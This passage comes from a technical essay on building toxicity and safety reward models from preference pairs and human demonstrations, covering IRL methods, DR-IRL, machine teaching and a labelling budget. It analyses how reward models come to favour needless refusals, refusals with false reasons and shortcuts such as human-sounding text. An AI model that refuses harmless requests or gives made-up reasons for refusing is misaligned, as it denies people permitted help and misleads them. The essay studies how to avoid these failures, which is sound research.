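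The second kind of pair is needed because safe answers to harmful prompts are often refusals. In the linear model, let the first feature be 1 if an answer contains nothing harmful and the second be 1 if it is a refusal. If every preferred answer is a refusal, every pair from a harmful prompt has the difference vector (1, 1), and training from zero weights could give weights of (2, 2). A pair that prefers a helpful answer to a needless refusal has the difference vector (0, −1), which lowers the weight on refusing. Training on both kinds of pair might give weights of (4, −2).

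| Prompt and answer | Features | Score with harmful prompts only | Score with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt, refusal | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless prompt, helpful answer | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless prompt, refusal | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

Both versions rank the answers to the harmful prompt correctly, so a test on harmful prompts would not reveal the problem. But with β = 1, RLHF on the first version would multiply the odds of refusing a harmless prompt, relative to answering it, by 7.4.

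A reward model that scores only toxicity faces the same risk. "I can't discuss that" contains no insult, so even a perfect toxicity score would not rank a helpful reply above it. If the non-toxic answers in the training pairs are mostly refusals, the model may rank the refusal higher. Polite questions about a minority or the meaning of a slur are good harmless prompts to include, because they share vocabulary with toxic text.

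NVIDIA's procedure also limits some of the biases that generated data can have. It collects answers from five open models and randomly picks one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt, so a single model's style is less likely to predict the label than in the IRL experiments, where the aligned model wrote every preferred answer. Using only one pair per prompt also avoids the repetition in the BeaverTails pairs.

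Because of the refusal templates, a reward model might still learn to penalise a stock apology instead of a needless refusal. NVIDIA trains its reward model on a mix of the safety pairs and human preference data, and its main table of results has no safety benchmark, so the effect of the safety pairs is unclear. The method also depends on the moderation classifier. If the classifier misses polite contempt, a contemptuous reply to a harmless prompt can pass as safe and enter the dataset as the preferred answer.

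## How should human demonstrations be collected?

A classifier is more likely to miss polite contempt than a person is to offer it as an example of good behaviour. This is one reason to collect demonstrations from people, but there is little evidence on how to do it. Joselowitz and colleagues advise collecting diverse examples with a strong signal, although the "expert" in their toy experiment was a language model trained with RLHF. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, also used such a model.

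These experiments show that bad demonstrations can ruin a reward model. In some runs, Joselowitz and colleagues took their demonstrations from a model whose RLHF had gone badly. The smaller reconstructed reward model then gave non-toxic test texts an average score of 406.15 and toxic ones 407.34, with standard deviations of about 1. If the scores are roughly normal, a toxic text would outscore a non-toxic one in about 80% of comparisons, although Joselowitz and colleagues describe the result as no clear distinction. A language model trained on this reward had a 16.5% probability of toxic output, up from 12.4% before RLHF.

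### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration doesn't show what makes an answer good, because it has no rejected alternative for comparison. Suppose a user writes "My code crashed again" and the demonstrator replies "That's annoying. What does the error message say?" The reply is short and polite and ends in a question, but a reward model can't learn from it alone which of these properties matter. Adding a rejected reply such as "What did you break this time, genius?" would create something close to a minimal pair, because the two replies differ mainly in politeness.

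Bou and colleagues, like Joselowitz and colleagues, use the base model's output as the rejected text. This is easy to do and works reasonably well when another language model wrote the preferred text. With human demonstrations, however, a person has written every preferred text (o+) and the base model has written every rejected one (o-).

In the linear reward model, let the first feature be 1 if a text shows no contempt and the second be 1 if it reads as though a person wrote it. Suppose 30% of the base model's outputs show contempt. Of 1,000 pairs, 300 then have the difference vector (1, 1) and 700 have (0, 1). Weights of (0, 1) rank every pair correctly, and no other weights of the same length give a larger minimum gap. A method that maximises the margin would therefore choose these weights, which reward human-sounding text and ignore contempt. RLHF on that reward would train the language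 model to sound human, for example by using typos and slang, but not to avoid contempt.

The remedy is to vary who wrote which side.

| Preferred text | Rejected text, showing contempt | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| written by a person | written by the base model | (1, 1) |
| written by a person | written by the same person | (1, 0) |
| written by the base model | written by a person | (1, −1) |

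Pairs of the second kind cancel out authorship, and an equal mix of the first and third kinds separates the two weights. The third kind also makes a good test, because a reward model that has learned the shortcut will score a person's insult above a machine's polite reply.

### Learning a reward by imitation

Methods that learn only from demonstrations still need something to contrast the demonstrations with. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using language models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters.

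The first, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrations from the language model's outputs, and rewards the language model for outputs that the second network classifies as demonstrations. This makes the authorship shortcut the goal of training. That suits a developer who wants to imitate the demonstrations in every respect, but not one who wants a toxicity score.

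GAIL was also difficult to train. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so that its outputs resembled them. If the rewards were negative, the model could learn to end its output immediately, and if they were positive, it often continued until it reached the length limit.

The second method, IQLearn, can work from the demonstrations alone. For each token a that follows the text s, the version in the paper minimises

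−log π(a|s) + λ·[V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]²,

where s′ is the text with the token added, V is the model's estimate of how well a text can continue, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The bracket is the reward that the model implicitly gives the token, up to scale, and λ sets how strongly training keeps these rewards small and consistent from one token to the next.

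Wulfmeier and colleagues varied the amount of data for two tasks, school maths problems (GSM8k) and one-sentence news summaries (XSUM). IQLearn outperformed fine-tuning at every size. On the smallest XSUM subsets, the fine-tuned model overfitted and got worse as training continued, while the IQLearn model did not. Imitation with a reward may therefore make better use of a small set of demonstrations, though the experiment measured the language model's task performance, not how well a reward model ranked texts.

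Wulfmeier and colleagues checked the learned rewards in another experiment by correlating each output's total reward with a standard measure of its quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths, compared with values near zero for fine-tuning. IQLearn can learn a reward without contrasting examples, but these figures come from a version that also trains on some of the model's own outputs, which the researchers found important for consistent correlations. The measures for summaries and translations count words shared with a reference text, so a high correlation partly means that the reward is higher for outputs that resemble the demonstrations.

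### DR-IRL

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of safety demonstrations among these studies. Its method, DR-IRL, uses 1,000 harmful instructions from each of seven categories, including insults.

1. The language model writes a refusal for each instruction, with a few short steps of reasoning. These 7,000 refusals are the demonstrations.
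2. For each category, a separate reward model learns to score the demonstrations above answers sampled from the current language model. After each round the language model changes to favour high-scoring answers, so the next round's rejected texts are harder to beat.
3. The seven finished reward models train the language model by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. DR-IRL also gives some prompts more weight than others.

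The second stage turns each demonstration into a preference pair by adding a sampled answer that is automatically labeled as rejected. With a linear reward, each update moves the weights in the direction of the demonstrations' average features minus the sampled answers' average features. If both groups are equally toxic on average, toxicity cancels out of the update, even when the two texts in a pair differ in toxicity.

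The table gives results for two language models. StrongReject measures how well a model resists attempts to get around its safety training, and higher scores are better. The WildChat figure is the share of highly toxic prompts from real conversations that the model refused.

| Training | StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat, Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject, Qwen-2-7B | WildChat, Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
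| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.470 | 50.7% | 0.495 | 58.5% |
| GRPO on preference data | 0.811 | 55.6% | 0.516 | 56.1% |
| GRPO with rewards from demonstrations | 0.892 | 67.5% | 0.596 | 72.0% |
| DR-IRL, with prompt weighting | 0.936 | 74.2% | 0.880 | 81.5% |

The closest comparison of preference pairs with demonstrations is between the second and third rows, where demonstrations did better on both models. But the two rows also differ in subject matter, in the balance between categories and in the number of reward models. The preference data covered general helpfulness as well as safety, whereas every demonstration was a refusal, and refusals score well on both tests.

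The gain from prompt weighting on Qwen, from 0.596 to 0.880, is surprisingly large. A prompt's weight is σ(d) divided by σ of the average d, times a factor shared by the whole category, where d is 1 minus the similarity between the demonstration and the model's current answer. If d lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, the part of the weight that varies within a category ranges only from 0.80 to 1.17. Cheng and colleagues also describe the weighting inconsistently, saying in one place that it favours the most challenging cases and in another that it gives easier ones more weight.

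The most important part of DR-IRL for data collection is its balance between categories, but the evidence on balance is indirect. Cheng and colleagues compared the seven reward models with a single one. Using seven took about 120 GPU hours instead of 100 and, for Llama, raised StrongReject from 0.918 to 0.936 and WildChat from 71.5% to 74.2%. Both versions seem to have used the same balanced data, so this comparison tests the value of separate models. A test of balance would compare these 7,000 demonstrations with 7,000 drawn in their natural proportions.

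Problems can also arise when nobody writes the demonstrations by hand. In response to the claim that rural children are less intelligent than city children, one refusal cites a "language barrier", although there was none. A reward model trained on it learns to favour a refusal with a false reason over an honest objection to the stereotype. The reward models ranked 91.1% of demonstrations above an ordinary reply from the language model, but the demonstrations have an unusual format, with terse reasoning before the refusal, and a reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly by recognising that format alone.

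### The smallest set that teaches a reward

How many demonstrations a learner needs, if someone chooses them well, is a question for machine teaching, the study of the smallest training set that leads a learner to a known target. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to IRL. They treat each demonstration as a set of constraints. If an expert takes action a when b was possible, then

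w·(μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where μ_a and μ_b hold the features that the expert can expect to collect after each action. For a single answer to a prompt, μ is just h(o), and the constraint says that the reward gap w·x is not negative.

In the linear model, w₁ is the weight for the absence of swearing and w₂ is the weight for the absence of contempt. Suppose contempt is worse than swearing, and a developer has four demonstrations, each paired with an alternative.

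| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | x | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | polite | swearing only | (1, 0) | w₁ ≥ 0 |
| B | polite | contempt only | (0, 1) | w₂ ≥ 0 |
| C | polite | swearing and contempt | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 |
| D | swearing only | contempt only | (−1, 1) | w₂ ≥ w₁ |

An example of D is "Damn, that's a nasty bug. Try restarting it" against "Even you should be able to restart it." A and D together require w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0, which implies both B and C. They also fix the order of all four kinds of answer from best to worst: polite, swearing only, contempt only, and both. B and C together include both kinds of toxicity but don't determine whether swearing is bad, because weights of (−1, 2), which reward swearing, satisfy both.

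Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does this for larger problems.

1. It computes the best behaviour under the true reward, and every constraint that this behaviour implies.
2. It removes the constraints that follow from others, here B and C.
3. It generates possible demonstrations and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining constraints, until none are left.

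In their example, an agent crosses a small grid with one grey cell that it should avoid. If a path starts where crossing the grey cell would not shorten the route, grey and white cells could still have the same reward. A path that starts in the top right corner and goes around the grey cell shows that the grey cell has a lower reward, and is as informative as the expert's complete policy. The same principle applies to demonstrations for a toxicity reward model. A polite reply to an insult is more informative than a polite reply to a friendly message, because nearly any reply to a friendly message would be polite, while the insulted writer passed up an obvious chance to be rude.

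The constraints fix only the order of the answers. Weights of (1, 2) and (1, 20) both satisfy A and D, but RLHF also uses the size of the gaps, so it would treat contempt very differently under the two weightings. A set that is sufficient in this theory may therefore be too small for a reward model.

### Why the teacher must know the reward

SCOT requires the true reward, which is what the developer is trying to learn. If swearing were worse than contempt, D would have the opposite label and require w₁ ≥ w₂, making A redundant and B essential. A developer who doesn't know which is worse has to get a judgement on D before choosing whether to collect A or B. Brown and Niekum therefore use SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. Across 100 random grids, asking about the state where the learner was least sure what to do ended up no better than asking at random, while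 a rule based on the worst plausible loss came close to SCOT.

The theory also assumes that demonstrations contain no errors. If the label on D is wrong, A and D together no longer imply that contempt is bad. With B still in the set, the model would still learn that contempt is worse than politeness, though it would get the order of swearing and contempt wrong. A minimal set leaves out redundant demonstrations like B, so each of its labels needs more checking than a label in a large pool.

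Human writers know more about the reward than the developer's model does, and they can teach it if asked. Brown and Niekum cite experiments by Ho and colleagues in which people gave different demonstrations when teaching a task than when simply doing it. A writer told to "reply politely" will probably produce many similar replies, while one told to "write the example that would correct a beginner who thinks only swearwords are rude" is more likely to produce something like D.

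Brown and Niekum also built a learner that assumes its demonstrations come from a good teacher. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations are both correct and a good choice of examples, and it learned faster than a standard method in a simulated ball-sorting task. This assumption is risky for toxicity because, if the writers never thought of veiled threats, the learner could infer from the missing examples that veiled threats don't matter.

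### Measuring what is still uncertain

A developer without a teacher who knows the reward needs another way to decide when there are enough demonstrations. Bou and colleagues propose tracking the range of reward functions that still fit the data. They start with a broad normal distribution over the weights w and update it using the Bradley–Terry model, adding the pairs in rounds that each start from the previous round's result. They measure the remaining uncertainty by log det Σ, the logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. They treat a steady fall as evidence that the data is determining the reward function.

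This single number can hide a gap in coverage, as the determinant in D-optimal design can. In the example with 1,000 swearing pairs and 10 contempt pairs, doubling either kind of pair lowers the number by the same amount.

Brown and Niekum found a similar problem with an earlier teaching method that adds demonstrations until the volume of plausible rewards is small. If a teacher shows that two actions are equally good, the volume drops to zero, even if the plausible rewards still differ in many other directions. On 20 random grids, the most accurate version of that method stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrated actions, and the learner made mistakes in 18.6% of states. SCOT used an average of 17.2 actions, and the learner made mistakes in 0.7% of states.

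Bou and colleagues also store a variance for each weight but no correlations between weights. This approximation fails when two features always occur together, such as insults and the name of a religious group. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs with x = (1, 1) and both weights start with a variance of 1. At Δ = 0, the true standard deviation of each weight is still 0.71 after training, because the data determines only the sum of the weights. The approximation gives 0.06, so the audit would report near certainty about two weights that the data can't separate.

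They treat a widening distribution as a warning of conflicting data, but with this model the fitted variances cannot rise from one round to the next if the optimiser works correctly, because a pair never removes information, even when it contradicts earlier pairs. Contradictory pairs can even speed up the narrowing by keeping the gaps close to zero, where each pair adds the most information. A better warning sign is a weight whose average moves by several standard deviations in one round.

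Another of their checks is easier to adopt. They use information gain to measure how much plausible reward models disagree about a text, then insert irrelevant keywords into the prompts. A sound reward model should become less certain, while one that relies on a shortcut may become more confident. A developer could do the same with typos and slang to test whether the model has learned to recognise human writing. To track coverage, the developer can train several reward models on random halves of the data and measure how much their reward gaps differ for each type of harm.

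### A procedure for collecting demonstrations

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. List the types of harm the reward model must recognise, including ones without any swearwords, and collect the same small number of demonstrations for each before adding more to any of them.
2. Pair each demonstration with a close toxic alternative from the same source. Writers should edit in both directions, from harmless to toxic and from toxic to harmless.
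3. Add harmless uses of sensitive words, such as a question about what a slur means, a complaint that quotes abuse, or friendly swearing. Pair some with a needless refusal and some, as ties, with an equally harmless text that lacks the word.
4. Set aside a random sample of the language model's outputs for testing before any selection begins, as well as some test pairs for each type of harm.
5. Retrain after every round and plot a separate learning curve for each type. Collect more only where the curve is still rising, and stop when all of them are flat.

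The table applies this to a budget of 2,000 judgements and five types of harm. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Use | Items | Judgements each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 40 pairs for each type | 200 pairs | 2 | 400 |
| Harmless uses of sensitive words | 100 pairs | 2 | 200 |
| Test pairs, 80 for each type | 400 pairs | 1 | 400 |
| Random test sample | 400 texts | 1 | 400 |
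| Later rounds, where curves still rise | 250 pairs | 2 | 500 |
| Third opinions on disagreements | up to 100 pairs | 1 | 100 |

Each training pair gets two judgements because a small set has few other pairs to outweigh a mistake. If 5% of judgements are random mistakes, the two judgements will disagree on about 52 of the 550 training pairs. The last row easily covers these disagreements. Both judgements will be wrong on only one or two pairs.

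Testing takes 40% of the budget, and the results are still imprecise. With 80 test pairs and an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points, so a curve can look flat while the model is still improving by a few points a round. If 5% of the language model's outputs are toxic, the random sample contains only about 20 toxic texts. The sample is large enough to estimate the overall rate of toxicity to within about 2 points, but not to judge each type of toxicity separately.

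### Exposure and cost

About 1,400 of these 2,000 judgements require someone to read a toxic text. In a random pool with 5% toxicity, about 100 would. Choosing informative examples reduces the number of labels needed, but a much larger share of the texts are toxic. If ten people split the 2,000 judgements, each reads about 140 toxic texts instead of 10.

Developers can reduce raters' exposure to toxic text without losing much information. Raters seldom disagree about explicit insults, so one judgement per insult is probably enough, and developers can stop collecting insults once the learning curve for them is flat. The remaining exposure would be more tolerable if developers mixed in the harmless pairs, limited the number of toxic texts each rater sees per day, and let raters decline particular types of harm.

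Writing probably takes more time than judging. The plan needs 950 pairs, including the test pairs. If writing a pair from scratch takes as long as ten judgements, writing them all would take as long as 9,500 judgements, nearly five times the whole judging budget. If editing an existing text takes as long as three judgements, the total falls to 2,850 judgements. These ratios are guesses, and the studies of demonstrations don't provide better estimates because Cheng and colleagues, Joselowitz and colleagues, and Bou and colleagues all had language models write the demonstrations.

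Expert writers are most likely to be worth the money for examples that depend on subtle cultural cues, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge their partly synthetic data may miss. Any fluent speaker can turn a polite reply into a crude insult, but writing coded slurs and veiled threats takes someone who knows how people use them. That person is often a member of the targeted group, who may also find them the most distressing to read. A developer could ask these experts to define the type of harm, write the first few pairs and settle disagreements, and have other writers use those examples as a guide for the remaining pairs.
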